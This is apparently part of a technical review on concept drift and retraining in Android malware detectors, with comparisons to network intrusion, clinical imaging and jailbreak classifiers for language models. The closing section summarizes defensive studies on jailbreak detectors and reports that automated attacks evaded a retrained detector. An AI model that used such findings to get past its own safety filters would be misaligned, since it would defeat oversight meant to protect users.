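HCC still leads the older methods on the two datasets that Chen and colleagues used, though its scores on AndroZoo are lower than they first reported. With 200 labels, HCC's score fell from 0.805 to 0.736 and the linear SVM's fell from 0.702 to 0.635, so HCC's lead stayed at about 0.10. With 400 labels, the lead shrank from 0.117 to 0.048. An operator with 400 labels therefore loses less performance by choosing the simpler linear SVM than the original results implied.

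CADE's ranking is less consistent across datasets. With 200 labels, it slightly outperformed the linear SVM on APIGraph (0.889 against 0.879) but fell far behind it on AndroZoo (0.502 against 0.635). Transcendent's results depend heavily on who adapted it. With 200 labels on APIGraph, credibility reached 0.882 in Chen and colleagues' version and 0.782 in this one. That gap is larger than most of the gaps between methods in either study, so a low score for Transcendent may reflect the implementation more than the use of credibility.

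CADE overtakes HCC on LAMDA with 400 labels, but both do poorly. HCC flagged about 90% of the benign apps, while CADE flagged 10% of them but missed 59% of the malware. If each month had the same mix of apps as its year, flagging every app would give an average F1 of about 0.48, which is higher than any of the four older methods achieved. Their ranking on this dataset therefore means little.

The sharp change in class balance that makes LAMDA so difficult comes partly from how the researchers collected it. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) aimed for 50,000 malicious and 50,000 benign apps a year, but recent malware was scarce in the archive, and they got only 794 malicious apps for 2024 and 23 for 2025. The 2025 data also includes 44,640 benign apps, so a detector that caught all 23 malicious apps and flagged just 0.1% of the benign ones would have an F1 of only about 0.5.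 In a separate test of CADE, the researchers measured an F1 of 0.890 on APIGraph and 0.441 on LAMDA, close to the figures in the table.

The MaMaDroid dataset covers the same 12 years with a steadier class balance. Haque and colleagues took about 10,000 LAMDA apps a year, 10% of them malicious except in the last two years. HCC was the best of the older methods at every budget, followed by CADE, Transcendent and the uncertainty-sampling baselines. But HCC had an F1 of only 0.300 even with 400 labels, which cover almost half of a typical month's apps. Better selection cannot help much when so many of the apps already have labels. The features, or the small first year of training data, may limit performance.

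CITADEL beat HCC on all four datasets at every label budget. With 50 labels a month, F1 on LAMDA was 0.709 for CITADEL and 0.374 for HCC. CITADEL also learns from unlabelled apps, so its lead can't be attributed to its selection rule alone.

Amalapuram and colleagues provide a comparison that includes Windows programs. They gave CADE and HCC 100 labels a month. The scores are again areas under the precision-recall curve, but this time they cover the initial months as well as the later ones. With full labels for the initial months, HCC led CADE on all three datasets:

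| Dataset | CADE | HCC | HCC with 20% of initial labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BODMAS (Windows) | 0.654 | 0.746 | 0.589 |
| AndroZoo | 0.667 | 0.880 | 0.791 |
| APIGraph | 0.886 | 0.957 | 0.938 |

On BODMAS, HCC did worse than CADE when HCC had only a fifth of its initial labels and CADE had all of its labels. HCC's lead on Windows malware therefore depends on how many labels it starts with, even with the same monthly labelling budget.

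The newest system, *HYDRA*, reports lower rates of both missed malware and false alarms than existing methods while using up to 87.5% fewer labels, or as few as one for every eight they use. Chen and colleagues reported the same ratio, and here too it can exaggerate a small difference if the other methods improve slowly with extra labels. HYDRA also replaces simple app features with graphs of the program's structure, so it may need fewer labels because of these features as much as because of the way it adapts to drift.

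Duplicate apps may have inflated many of the Android results. *ADAPT* (2025), a study of detectors that update themselves without analysts, notes that both of Chen and colleagues' datasets originally contained duplicates. The cleaned versions have about 45% fewer malicious apps for APIGraph as a whole and about 72% fewer for the last two years of AndroZoo. Once an analyst has labelled one copy of an app, a classifier should easily classify the other copies, so duplicates make each label look more useful than it would be against new malware.

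*ADAPT* also shows that a better selection rule may improve the classifier only a little. It regularly retrained an ordinary neural network on the cleaned data with the true label of every app. The network's F1 was 0.890 on APIGraph and 0.746 on AndroZoo, compared with 0.570 and 0.409 without retraining. Removing duplicates had cut the share of malware in the AndroZoo test months to about 4%, which lowers F1 by itself. But even with every label, the network missed a third of the malware in those months.

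## How should the model be retrained once drifting samples are labelled?

The network in that last test had a true label for every app. In the ordinary loop, analysts add only 50 to 400 new labels a month to tens of thousands of old ones. How much the new labels help depends partly on how the operator combines them with the old ones.

### Cold and warm start

A cold start trains the model from random weights, whereas a warm start continues from the previous month's weights, usually at a lower learning rate. For example, Herzog and colleagues first trained HCC on APIGraph for 250 passes through the data, then updated it each month with another 100 passes at 5% of the original learning rate.

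The first year of APIGraph contains 30,533 apps, so 200 newly labelled apps make up less than 1% of the combined set. A random batch of 1,024 apps includes about seven of them. After a cold start, a network therefore learns almost entirely from old apps at first.

Chen and colleagues argue that a warm start reduces this imbalance. Training changes the weights most in response to apps with large losses. The model already fits the old apps well, so their losses are small, while many of the new apps have large losses. Suppose an old app exerts an average pull of 0.01 on the weights and a new one exerts 1. The old apps' pulls then add up to about 305 and the new apps' to 200, so the new apps account for about 40% of the total. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained from a cold start also comes to fit the old apps better than the new ones, though later in training.

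The table shows average F1 for an ordinary neural network with uncertainty sampling and for the improved version of CADE:

| Dataset | Method | Start | 50 labels | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APIGraph | Neural network | Cold | 0.838 | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.893 |
| | | Warm | 0.849 | 0.880 | 0.885 | 0.892 |
| | CADE | Cold | 0.864 | 0.884 | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| | | Warm | 0.863 | 0.872 | 0.900 | 0.906 |
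| AndroZoo | Neural network | Cold | 0.595 | 0.653 | 0.685 | 0.737 |
| | | Warm | 0.628 | 0.640 | 0.700 | 0.755 |
| | CADE | Cold | 0.672 | 0.612 | 0.677 | 0.779 |
| | | Warm | 0.675 | 0.709 | 0.712 | 0.680 |

Warm start won 11 of these 16 comparisons, and Chen and colleagues conclude that it is better for neural networks in malware detection. But the average gain was only about 0.01 for the ordinary network and half that for CADE. On AndroZoo, warm start raised CADE's F1 by 0.10 with 100 labels and lowered it by 0.10 with 400. With 400 labels, the warm-started version missed 43% of the malware and the cold-started one missed 30%. An operator should therefore test both options on recent months. The comparisons leave out HCC, which Chen and colleagues ran with warm start throughout.

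Warm start more reliably saves computing time. In Herzog and colleagues' tests on the Transcendent data, CADE took 28.8 hours with cold start and 15.9 hours with warm start over 48 monthly updates. The choice hardly matters for a linear SVM, which has a single best solution that training should reach from any starting point. All 48 updates of the linear Drebin classifier took about two minutes.

### Training on less of the old data

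Discarding some of the old labels also gives new ones more influence. The first year of the Transcendent data has 57,740 apps. Fifty new labels a month add 0.1% to that each time, and the 2,400 added over four years equal only 4% of the original set. Herzog and colleagues cut the first year to 4,800 apps, or 400 a month. The same 2,400 labels would then make up a third of the training data.

They tried this with DeepDrebin, an ordinary neural network that uses Drebin's features, retraining it from scratch each month:

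| Labels a month | First-year data | AndroZoo: F1 | Missed malware | APIGraph: F1 | Missed malware | Transcendent: F1 | Missed malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | All | 0.54 | 58% | 0.90 | 15% | 0.83 | 19% |
| 50 | 4,800 apps | 0.71 | 40% | 0.90 | 15% | 0.81 | 27% |
| 200 | All | 0.60 | 54% | 0.92 | 12% | 0.87 | 12% |
| 200 | 4,800 apps | 0.82 | 27% | 0.92 | 12% | 0.87 | 14% |

On AndroZoo with 200 labels, discarding nine-tenths of the first year's data halved the share of missed malware. F1 also rose by 0.17 with 100 labels and by 0.14 with 400. F1 barely changed on the other two datasets, and Herzog and colleagues describe performance there as stable, but with 50 labels on Transcendent the share of missed malware rose from 19% to 27%.

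The AndroZoo gain may be large partly because the baseline was weak. Chen and colleagues' network, also trained from scratch on AndroZoo with 200 labels a month, reached 0.685. The number of passes through the data was also fixed, so a smaller training set meant far fewer training steps. The improvement could therefore come partly from less overfitting to the first year, not only from the greater share of new apps.

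HCC, which already used warm start, changed much less on AndroZoo. Its F1 fell by 0.03 with 50 labels, rose by 0.03 with 100 and 0.04 with 200, and stayed the same with 400. A smaller base made HCC steadier on APIGraph with 400 labels, where the standard deviation of its monthly F1 fell from 0.15 with the full first year to 0.04 with 4,800 apps.

Which old apps are kept seems to matter little. A random draw that preserved the share of malware worked as well as keeping the apps the classifier was least certain about. But a random draw can leave few or no apps from small malware families. The first year of AndroZoo contains 121 malware families, and a sample of 4,800 apps would include about 480 malicious ones, or four per family on average. If a family disappears from the training data, the detector could miss it when it returns.

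### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

All these experiments used monthly retraining. An operator could instead retrain only when a stream test, such as a conformal martingale, indicates that the data have changed. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared never retraining, retraining on every batch, and retraining only after an alarm.

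The researchers used 23,190 malicious Android apps from five families. In each of 20 tasks, a classifier had to tell one family from another. They sorted the first family's apps by date and split them into batches of 50, using 30 from each batch for training and 20 for testing. They added the same 50 apps from the second family to every batch, split the same way.

The best of the three alarms uses a one-class SVM, a model that draws a boundary around most of the apps in one batch. The alarm tracks the ratio of apps outside the boundary to apps inside it. If five of 50 apps are outside, the ratio is 5/45, or 0.11. If 15 of the 50 apps in the next batch are outside, the ratio rises to 15/35, or 0.43. The operator retrains the classifier when the ratio changes by more than a set threshold, then fits a new boundary to the latest batch. Of the other two alarms, one compares how clearly successive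 batches form clusters, and the other measures the distance between their distributions with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy.

With a neural network as the classifier and typical alarm settings, the averages were:

| Policy | Accuracy | Retraining avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 0.825 | All |
| Retrain on every batch | 0.967 | None |
| One-class SVM alarm | 0.949 | Over 65% |
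| Clustering alarm | 0.948 | Over 58% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy alarm | 0.938 | Over 69% |

The one-class SVM alarm lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, but this raised the error rate from 3.3% to 5.1%, an increase of about half.

The experiment does not closely resemble deployment. None of the apps were benign, and each alarm monitored a single known family, whereas an operator has to handle a mixed stream. Berruz Chungata and colleagues also chose each classifier's settings using the test apps from its own batch, because they had too few apps for a separate validation set. They describe the results as an upper bound. Choosing settings this way probably favoured frequent retraining, since a classifier retrained on every batch had settings chosen for every test, while the one that was never retrained had them chosen only for the first.

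Retraining only after an alarm saves little computation for a linear classifier that updates in seconds, but much more for CADE or HCC. It could also save analysts' time if they label apps only after an alarm. But a family too small to set off the alarm could then stay unlabelled, so an operator with a fixed team of analysts has good reason to keep the monthly schedule and use the alarm for extra updates.

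### Learning from the model's own labels

Analysts never see most of each month's apps. A classifier can still train on these apps by treating its own predictions as true labels, a technique called pseudo-labelling. DroidEvolver updated itself this way, with no human labels after deployment. According to Chen and colleagues, later work found that it quickly degraded as it trained on its own mistakes.

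Suppose a new malware family produces 100 apps a month and the classifier labels 70 of them benign. Retraining on these pseudo-labels teaches it to associate the family's features with benign software, so the next month it labels 85 of the family's apps benign. If it keeps retraining this way, with no outside labels to correct it, its mistakes reinforce each other. Pseudo-labels are safest for apps like those the classifier already handles well, but it has the least to learn from those apps.

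Haque and colleagues try to limit the damage in CITADEL with a steady supply of analysts' labels and the entry rule described earlier, which requires 95% confidence on a lightly altered copy before the classifier trains on a more heavily altered one. The training loss, apart from the contrastive term, is

average loss on labelled apps + λ · average loss on unlabelled apps

Unlabelled apps below the 95% threshold contribute zero. With λ = 1, as in CITADEL, the labelled and unlabelled averages have equal weight, so a large number of unlabelled apps cannot outweigh the labelled ones.

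The heavier alteration is also meant to help the classifier learn new features. Suppose a malicious app has a permission request that the classifier learned from older malware and a function call that was absent from its training data. The lightly altered copy probably keeps the permission, so the classifier confidently labels it malicious. If the heavily altered copy loses the permission, the classifier can only reproduce that label by relying on the function call. On APIGraph, which has 1,159 features, a 5% chance of flipping each one changes about 58 of them. Most features are absent from any given app, so most flips add a feature instead of removing one, and the classifier probably has to rely on new features less often than the example suggests.

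CITADEL outperformed the older methods, but its confidence threshold does not stop the most harmful mistakes. If the classifier is 99% certain that a trojan is benign, the trojan passes the threshold, and training on altered copies of it reinforces the error. Only an analyst's label can correct the error, and analysts rarely see such a trojan.

Amalapuram and colleagues avoid explicit pseudo-labels in SEED. For each unlabelled app, they look for stored labelled apps within a certain angle of its embedding, widening the angle step by step until they find some or reach a maximum. If they find none, they leave the app out of training. Otherwise, they take the most common label among these neighbours and pair the app with the closest neighbour that has that label. The maximum angle is smaller when more labels are available, since a good match should then be nearby.

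For a pair of apps, one labelled and one unlabelled, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the dot product of the classifier's two outputs. If the labelled app has probabilities of 0.9 malicious and 0.1 benign and the unlabelled one has 0.8 and 0.2, the dot product is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 and the loss is 0.30. If the unlabelled app has 0.2 and 0.8 instead, the loss is 1.35. Training therefore pulls the two predictions together, which has much the same effect as copying the label. It still pushes the prediction for a trojan close to a benign app towards "benign", but the pairing rule keeps isolated apps out of training, and copied labels would be least reliable for those apps.

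SEED detected later malware better than HCC when both had labels for the same fifth of the initial data. The gain in the area under the precision-recall curve was 40% on BODMAS and 14% on AndroZoo, averaged over several monthly budgets.

*ADAPT* returns to pseudo-labelling and reports consistent improvements over earlier versions of the technique. Its test with true labels for every app suggests a limit to what such methods can achieve, since pseudo-labels are at best as accurate as true ones.

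### Malware that an update stops catching

An update can also cause forgetting, where a network loses earlier knowledge as it learns from new data. This matters in malware detection because old families return and new ones reuse old code. The monthly loop limits forgetting by keeping every labelled app in the training set, but a large antivirus company may receive hundreds of thousands of samples a day and cannot keep them all.

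A security regression is more specific: the old version of the detector caught a malicious app and the new version misses it. Average scores can hide such cases. Suppose an operator runs both versions on the same 100 malicious apps:

| | New version catches it | New version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old version caught it | 73 | 7 |
| Old version missed it | 12 | 8 |

The update raises the number of detections from 80 to 85, but it misses seven malicious apps that the old version caught. These misses are called negative flips, and they make up 7% of all the malware in the test, or 9% of the old version's detections. To find them, the operator has to keep a fixed collection of past malware, including old and rare families, and run both versions on it before each release. A similar test on benign apps shows which ones the update would newly block.

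Regressions can occur even if the training data hardly change. Two networks that start from different random weights can have the same error rate but make different mistakes, so retraining from scratch every month is likely to cause some negative flips each time.

Regression-aware training adds a penalty for them. One version, positive-congruent training, began in image classification, and researchers have since adapted it to Android malware detectors that learn continually. In a simple form, the loss is

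ordinary loss + average of w · (new output − old output)²

The penalty weight w is large for apps that the old version classified correctly and small or zero for the rest. If the old version gave a malicious app a probability of 0.95 and the new one gives it 0.60, the penalty pulls the probability back up, even though the label is still correct. If the old version wrongly gave the app 0.10, the new one can move to 0.90 with little or no penalty. The penalty covers only apps in the training data, so it works better if these still include old malware. If the penalty is too strong, the detector adapts more slowly to new malware families.

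To limit forgetting, SEED mixes stored labelled apps into each new round of training and restricts how the weights may change. After each month of the initial period, it records the directions in which that month's malware pushed the weights, then removes those directions from later updates. In two dimensions, if the recorded direction is (1, 0) and training on the new data would change the weights by (3, 4), SEED applies only (0, 4). The update leaves the classifier's behaviour on the old malware roughly unchanged. Because SEED records these directions only for malware, it does less to prevent new false alarms on old benign apps.

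Amalapuram and colleagues measured retention on separate test apps from the initial period. On AndroZoo, SEED with 20% of the labels scored 0.878 on that period's malware, compared with 0.812 for HCC with the same share of labels. They also tested general continual learning methods with full labels. One that replays a balanced selection of old examples scored 0.925 on the early malware but only 0.781 on later malware. Another, which adjusts any update that would harm performance on stored examples, scored 0.901 on the early malware and 0.938 on the later malware. A method can therefore perform well on both old and new malware, but doing well on the old does not guarantee doing well on the new. These scores are averages and do not count negative flips.

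### Late and wrong labels

Real analysts are much slower than the simulated one in these experiments. Herzog and colleagues cite figures of four hours to six weeks for a full manual analysis of one sample. Antivirus scanners are quicker, but their verdicts on a new variant can differ for weeks and may keep changing for months.

An operator can train on early labels, some of which are wrong, or wait for better ones while drift makes the detector less accurate. Warm start makes early labelling mistakes more harmful. If newly labelled apps influence the model most because they fit it badly, a wrongly labelled app can also have a lot of influence. Discarding old data also increases the weight of each wrong label.

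SEED keeps newly labelled apps out of its store of replayed examples for one, three or eleven months. Training reuses stored apps, so a wrong label there harms the model repeatedly. The one-month delay allows for quick corrections, and the eleven-month delay gives the scanners' verdicts time to settle. An operator who keeps all the training data could do something similar by rechecking each label after a few months and correcting any that have changed before the next update.

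Adversaries can also try to influence the drift score and the retraining data, so new labels need some checking before they are used to update a deployed model.

### Measuring the real error rate

The labels from the monthly loop are a poor guide to how well the detector is doing. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty sampling selects unrepresentative apps near the decision boundary, and suggest testing more varied or stratified selection. The bias affects training, because half the selected apps may be malicious in a month when only a tenth of all apps are, and it affects measurement even more.

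Suppose 5,000 apps arrive in a month and the detector gets 75 of them wrong. Analysts label the 200 most suspect apps and find 45 errors. The error rate is 22.5% among the labelled apps but 1.5% across all the apps. The operator cannot work out the overall rate from these labels, because the other 30 errors are among the 4,800 apps that nobody has examined. A better drift score would raise the error rate among labelled apps, since analysts would find more of the detector's errors.

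As with conformal coverage, the remedy is to label a small random sample of the remaining apps. If the operator labelled 50 a month, they would usually find no errors, since only about one in 160 of these apps is misclassified. Over a year, however, the sample would grow to 600 apps and contain about four errors. That implies about 32 unseen errors a month, or 77 in total with the 45 that analysts already find, which is close to the true 75. An estimate based on four errors is rough, but the sample would still reveal a serious failure. If unseen errors rose to 200 a month, it would contain about two every month.

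An operator who worries mainly about missed malware can limit the sample to apps that the detector classified as benign. The operator can then add the audited apps to the training data, because the detector made its predictions before the labels arrived. Fifty labels are an eighth of a budget of 400 but all of the smallest budget in these studies. An operator with so few labels could audit five or ten apps a month but would need years to get a comparable estimate.

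## Do the findings hold outside Android malware?

Whether these findings carry over to another field depends mainly on four conditions. HCC needs a usable hierarchy of labels, such as families within the malicious class, and CADE needs reliable class labels. True labels must arrive soon enough for retraining to help. Whether the drift is deliberate also matters, because an adversary can target the region among ordinary benign inputs where all the scores are weak, while accidental drift reaches it only by chance. Finally, the burden of handling rejected cases limits how many predictions an operator can withhold.

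| Field | Finer labels | When true labels arrive | Deliberate adaptation | Cost of a rejected case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware | Malware families | Hours to months | Yes | Extra work for an analyst |
| Network intrusion | Attack types | After an investigation, if at all | Partly | Extra work, multiplied by a huge volume |
| Clinical images | Disease grades, tissue types | With the ordinary diagnosis | No | One ordinary reading by a specialist |
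| Prompts to language models | Kinds of harm or of attack | Days to weeks | Yes | A delayed or refused answer |

### Network intrusion

*FIRCE* (Barrett, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies Transcendent's conformal evaluators to network traffic. Each input is a flow, a summary of one connection that includes its duration, packet sizes and timing. A neural network labels it benign or malicious. The flows arrive in chunks, and when low credibility in a chunk signals drift, the system retrains the classifier and recalibrates the evaluator on a rolling buffer of recent flows.

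The researchers recorded eight hours of traffic from each of ten household devices and launched four kinds of flooding attack at scheduled times. A second recording, used for testing, added a fifth kind. They also trained the system on two public datasets, CICIDS2018 and UNSW-NB15, and tested it on the second recording, which is like moving a detector to a new network.

| Training data | Evaluator | F1 | Recalibrations | Running time |
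|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network | Inductive | 0.9999 | 0 | 10 minutes |
| | Cross-conformal | 0.9998 | 2 | 13 minutes |
| | Approximate cross-conformal | 0.9999 | 2 | 11 minutes |
| CICIDS2018 | Inductive | 0.929 | 2 | 94 minutes |
| | Cross-conformal | 0.981 | 2 | 276 minutes |
| | Approximate cross-conformal | 0.982 | 2 | 100 minutes |
| UNSW-NB15 | Inductive | 0.993 | 0 | 10 minutes |
| | Cross-conformal | 0.986 | 7 | 30 minutes |
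| | Approximate cross-conformal | 0.989 | 4 | 12 minutes |

These scores are high, but they are weak evidence of how well the evaluators handle drift. In two of the three settings the inductive evaluator never triggered retraining, yet its F1 was at least as high as that of both cross-conformal evaluators, which did trigger it. A fourth evaluator, the approximate transductive one, recalibrated four times in each of these settings and scored only slightly higher than the inductive one (1.0000 on the same network and 0.995 with UNSW-NB15). The new attack was probably too similar to the old ones to make classification much harder. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mostly flooding attacks. They don't report the share of flows rejected, so the workload for analysts is unknown.

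The approximate cross-conformal evaluator is their own addition. It saves time by training one classifier on all the data and computing reference scores for the same data, fold by fold. The classifier has therefore seen every reference example, which the other evaluators are designed to avoid. F1 didn't drop here, but the conformal guarantee no longer applies.

Speed matters much more for a stream of network flows than for a monthly batch of apps. With UNSW-NB15 as the training data, checking for drift after every flow led to 3,133 recalibrations and took 57 hours. Barrett and colleagues instead checked in chunks of varying size, halving the chunk size when a running average of the drift rate exceeded 20% and increasing it by a fixed step when the average was below 5%. This took seven recalibrations and half an hour, with a slightly higher F1. But each retraining also used true labels for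 recent flows, which the researchers had because they scheduled the attacks themselves. On a real network, someone would have to investigate the flows to get those labels.

The other difference is in the benign class. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) notes that both attacks and background traffic drift in this field. *Generative Active Adaptation for Drifting and Imbalanced Network Intrusion Detection* (Gupta, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how far each class moved between CIC-IDS 2017, recorded on a small network, and CIC-IDS 2018, recorded on a much larger one. Benign traffic moved furthest, and the attack types moved 0.06 to 0.62 times as far. In Android data, by contrast, performance on benign apps barely declined over time.

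A classifier trained on the 2017 data had an F1 of 0.61 on the 2018 data, compared with 0.93 after full retraining on the 2018 data. Uncertainty sampling raised the F1 to 0.74 with labels for 1% of the new data. In one selection of about 800 flows, 578 belonged to a single type of attack and none to three other types. CADE reached only 0.72 with 40% of the data labelled. Gupta and colleagues suggest that known classes had moved in CADE's embedding and that attacks now overlapped with benign traffic. CADE's earlier success on IDS2018 came from a test in which only one attack was new. But 40% of a dataset should be enough to retrain a classifier fairly well, however the samples are chosen, so the low score may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues adapted CADE.

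The paper's selection rule favours flows that are common in the new data and rare in the old. It reached 0.82 with 1% of the labels, and adding synthetic examples of rare attacks raised this to 0.86.

They also trained two classifiers on a month of traffic from a Spanish internet provider and tested them on the next month. F1 was 0.69 for a neural network and 0.74 for boosted decision trees. After the most uncertain 1% was labelled, F1 rose to 0.90 for the trees but was 0.68 for the neural network, so an uncertainty score that greatly helps one classifier can fail to help another.

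An operator can therefore easily compute softmax uncertainty and credibility on network traffic, and can try CADE if the network stays much the same. HCC could use attack types in place of malware families, but there seems to be no published test of its pseudo loss on traffic. Its search for neighbours among all the training examples would also be slow on a fast stream, and benign traffic that has moved away from the old benign examples would get high scores. Rejecting individual flows is rarely practical with any of the scores. At a million flows a day, even a 1% rejection rate means 10,000 rejected flows, so it makes more sense to group similar flows or to use the scores to decide when to retrain.

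### Clinical images

Nobody is trying to fool a classifier of medical images, and drift often starts on a known date, such as the day a hospital replaces a scanner. In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) tested conformal prediction on prostate biopsies from a Stockholm screening trial. They trained a classifier on 6,951 biopsies and used another 837 to calibrate each class separately. At a 99.9% confidence level, the system output "benign", "cancer" or both, and biopsies with both labels went to a pathologist.

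| Test biopsies | Number | Errors without rejection | Errors with rejection | Sent to a pathologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same laboratory and scanners | 794 | 14 | 1 | 175 (22%) |
| Rare tissue types | 179 | 44 | 3 | 143 (80%) |

The rare tissue included unusual cancers and harmless conditions that look like cancer. The system rejected far more of these biopsies, as it should, because it had seen little or no such tissue in training.

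Olsson and colleagues did not compare this with rejecting the least confident predictions. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, cite the Olsson study as an example of misuse. They argue that single-label predictions tend to be more accurate only because the network was more confident about them, and that conformal prediction doesn't control the accuracy of that group. This fits the earlier results on Windows malware, where a plain threshold on the same probability did at least as well.

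The next three tests used slides from new sources: 449 from a scanner absent from the training data, 330 from another laboratory and scanner, and 1,220 from a hospital in Stavanger, Norway. The error rates no longer matched the chosen levels in any of the tests, and with the new scanner they were too high at every level. But a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing the new predictions with those on the calibration set needed only 49 biopsies to detect the new scanner, and 10 and 12 for the two outside laboratories.

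A hospital that skips such a check may get no warning from the rejection rate. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) gives an example from patient records instead of images. Its kidney-disease models had a target coverage of 90%, but their actual coverage on patients from a different source was only 22% to 25%. For two of the models, about three-quarters of the predictions were wrong, yet at least 99% of the prediction sets still contained a single label. Rejecting sets with several labels would therefore have caught almost none of the errors.

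Recalibrating on local cases can restore coverage when a classifier moves to a new site. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue images from three clinics and tested them on images from two others. The coverage guarantee failed at the new clinics, but recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from those clinics restored it. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, recalibrating on 1,000 images from an outside dataset gave 90.2% coverage against a 90% target.

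Small calibration sets are risky, but a thousand labelled images may be hard to get for a rare disease. The usual coverage guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, whereas a hospital normally calibrates once and uses the result for many patients. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, calibrated a colon tissue classifier many times with a 90% coverage target. Coverage fell below 85% in 19% of the calibrations with ten images and in practically none with 200.

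With ten images, the cutoff is the highest of the ten scores. It covers less than 85% of future cases if all ten scores fall in the lowest 85% of the distribution. The chance of that is 0.85^10, or about 20%.

Olsson and colleagues' calibration set was also too small for the confidence level they chose. It contained 366 biopsies with cancer, so the smallest p-value above zero was 1/366, or about 0.003. At a 99.9% confidence level, the system rules out a label only if its p-value is 0.001 or less. It could therefore rule out cancer only when the p-value was zero, meaning that the biopsy looked less like cancer than all 366 examples. Even without drift, that can happen to as many as 1 in 367 cancers, or about 0.3%, which is about three times the stated error level of 0.1%. The single error among 354 cancers in the main test is consistent with this. Guaranteeing 99.9% confidence would require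 at least 999 calibration biopsies in each class.

Finding people to review rejected cases is nevertheless easier in pathology than in malware detection. A pathologist would ordinarily read every biopsy, so a rejected one adds no work and each accepted one can save a reading. Routine diagnosis also provides true labels, at least for the biopsies that people still read.

When 23 specialists graded 87 biopsies, they often disagreed about how aggressive a cancer was. Cancer grades would be an awkward substitute for malware families in HCC, because its loss would pull biopsies together based on disputed labels and treat grades 1 and 2 as no more alike than grades 1 and 5.

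Softmax uncertainty and credibility both suit clinical imaging if the hospital recalibrates after each change of equipment. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* found that rejecting images for which an ensemble's predictions had high entropy made the remaining predictions more reliable when image acquisition changed, but left a comparison with conformal prediction to future work. CADE could use diagnoses as its classes. No published study seems to compare all four scores on clinical images.

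### Prompts to language models

Many companies use a separate classifier to screen prompts for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a language model's safety training. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) examines how such a classifier's performance changes over time, using about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary prompts dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first, and 5.5% nine months later. Its performance declined much more slowly than in the Android tests, but a service with many users needs very low error rates.

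Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector regularly, using either true labels for every prompt or the detector's own predictions as labels. The table shows the share of jailbreaks detected at a false positive rate of 0.1% in the first row and 0.3% in the others.

| Initial labelled data | Retraining | Never retrained | Own predictions | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
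| One week | Weekly | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week | Monthly | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| One week | Every two months | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

With a month of labelled data to start from, the jailbreak detector recovered nearly all its lost performance by retraining on its own labels, with no new human ones. A similar approach had failed in DroidEvolver on Android malware. The jailbreak detector probably did better because it began with very few errors and the jailbreaks changed slowly, so most of its own labels were right. With only a week of initial data, the benefit shrank as retraining became less frequent, and it disappeared at two-month intervals.

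Retraining on only the least certain half of the prompts also did badly. At a false positive rate of 1%, detection fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, just below the 98.0% achieved without any retraining. The detector was trained on its own least reliable predictions instead of an analyst's labels, so this result isn't evidence against uncertainty sampling.

The data also make the task easier than it would be in practice. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks were drawn from only 76 templates, so the detector is often tested on new copies of jailbreaks it was trained on, much like the duplicate apps in the Android datasets. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers do not adapt to the detector. When they tried two kinds of automated attack absent from the data, the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that had produced harmful answers.

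True labels for new attacks take more than a week to arrive at some companies. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that people at the security company Sangfor used to need between a few days and two weeks to find a new threat, label examples and retrain the classifier. An automated system, built at Sangfor by some of the paper's authors, cut this to between 16 and 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. In two months it handled 14 of 15 new threats without further help.

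Part of that system scores each conversation by its average distance from its ten nearest training examples in a general-purpose embedding, and keeps those that score above the 99th percentile for the training data. It groups these conversations, and a person reviews only groups with at least 30 members. This avoids the repetitive lists that CADE can produce, though a rare new threat may go unnoticed. Sangfor uses the score to find new harmful topics but still relies on people to find new jailbreak techniques, because Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection of those too unreliable.

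*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) combines distance with conformal p-values, much as Barbero and colleagues had suggested for CADE and Transcend. The method measures how far a prompt's internal representation in the language model lies from each known source of attacks, and converts each distance into a p-value. It raises an alarm if, for three checks in a row, no single known source explains the last ten prompts.

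One study left each of 11 attack methods out of the known set in turn, then switched to it halfway through a stream of 1,000 prompts. The drift alarm detected 46% of the switches, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 65%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source. Detection depended almost entirely on the new method's distance from the nearest known one (correlation 0.98). The streams contained only attack prompts, but a real service would first have to separate these from ordinary ones.

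In this field, a rejected prompt can seldom wait for an analyst because a user is waiting for an answer. The service can instead refuse the prompt or send it to a slower automatic check. In an offline test, Qian and colleagues sent every prompt after the alarm to stricter review. If the review is assumed to stop every attack it receives, this raised the share of successful attacks blocked from 39.7% to 47.1% for one existing classifier. It also meant reviewing an extra 8% of prompts in the streams with a new attack.

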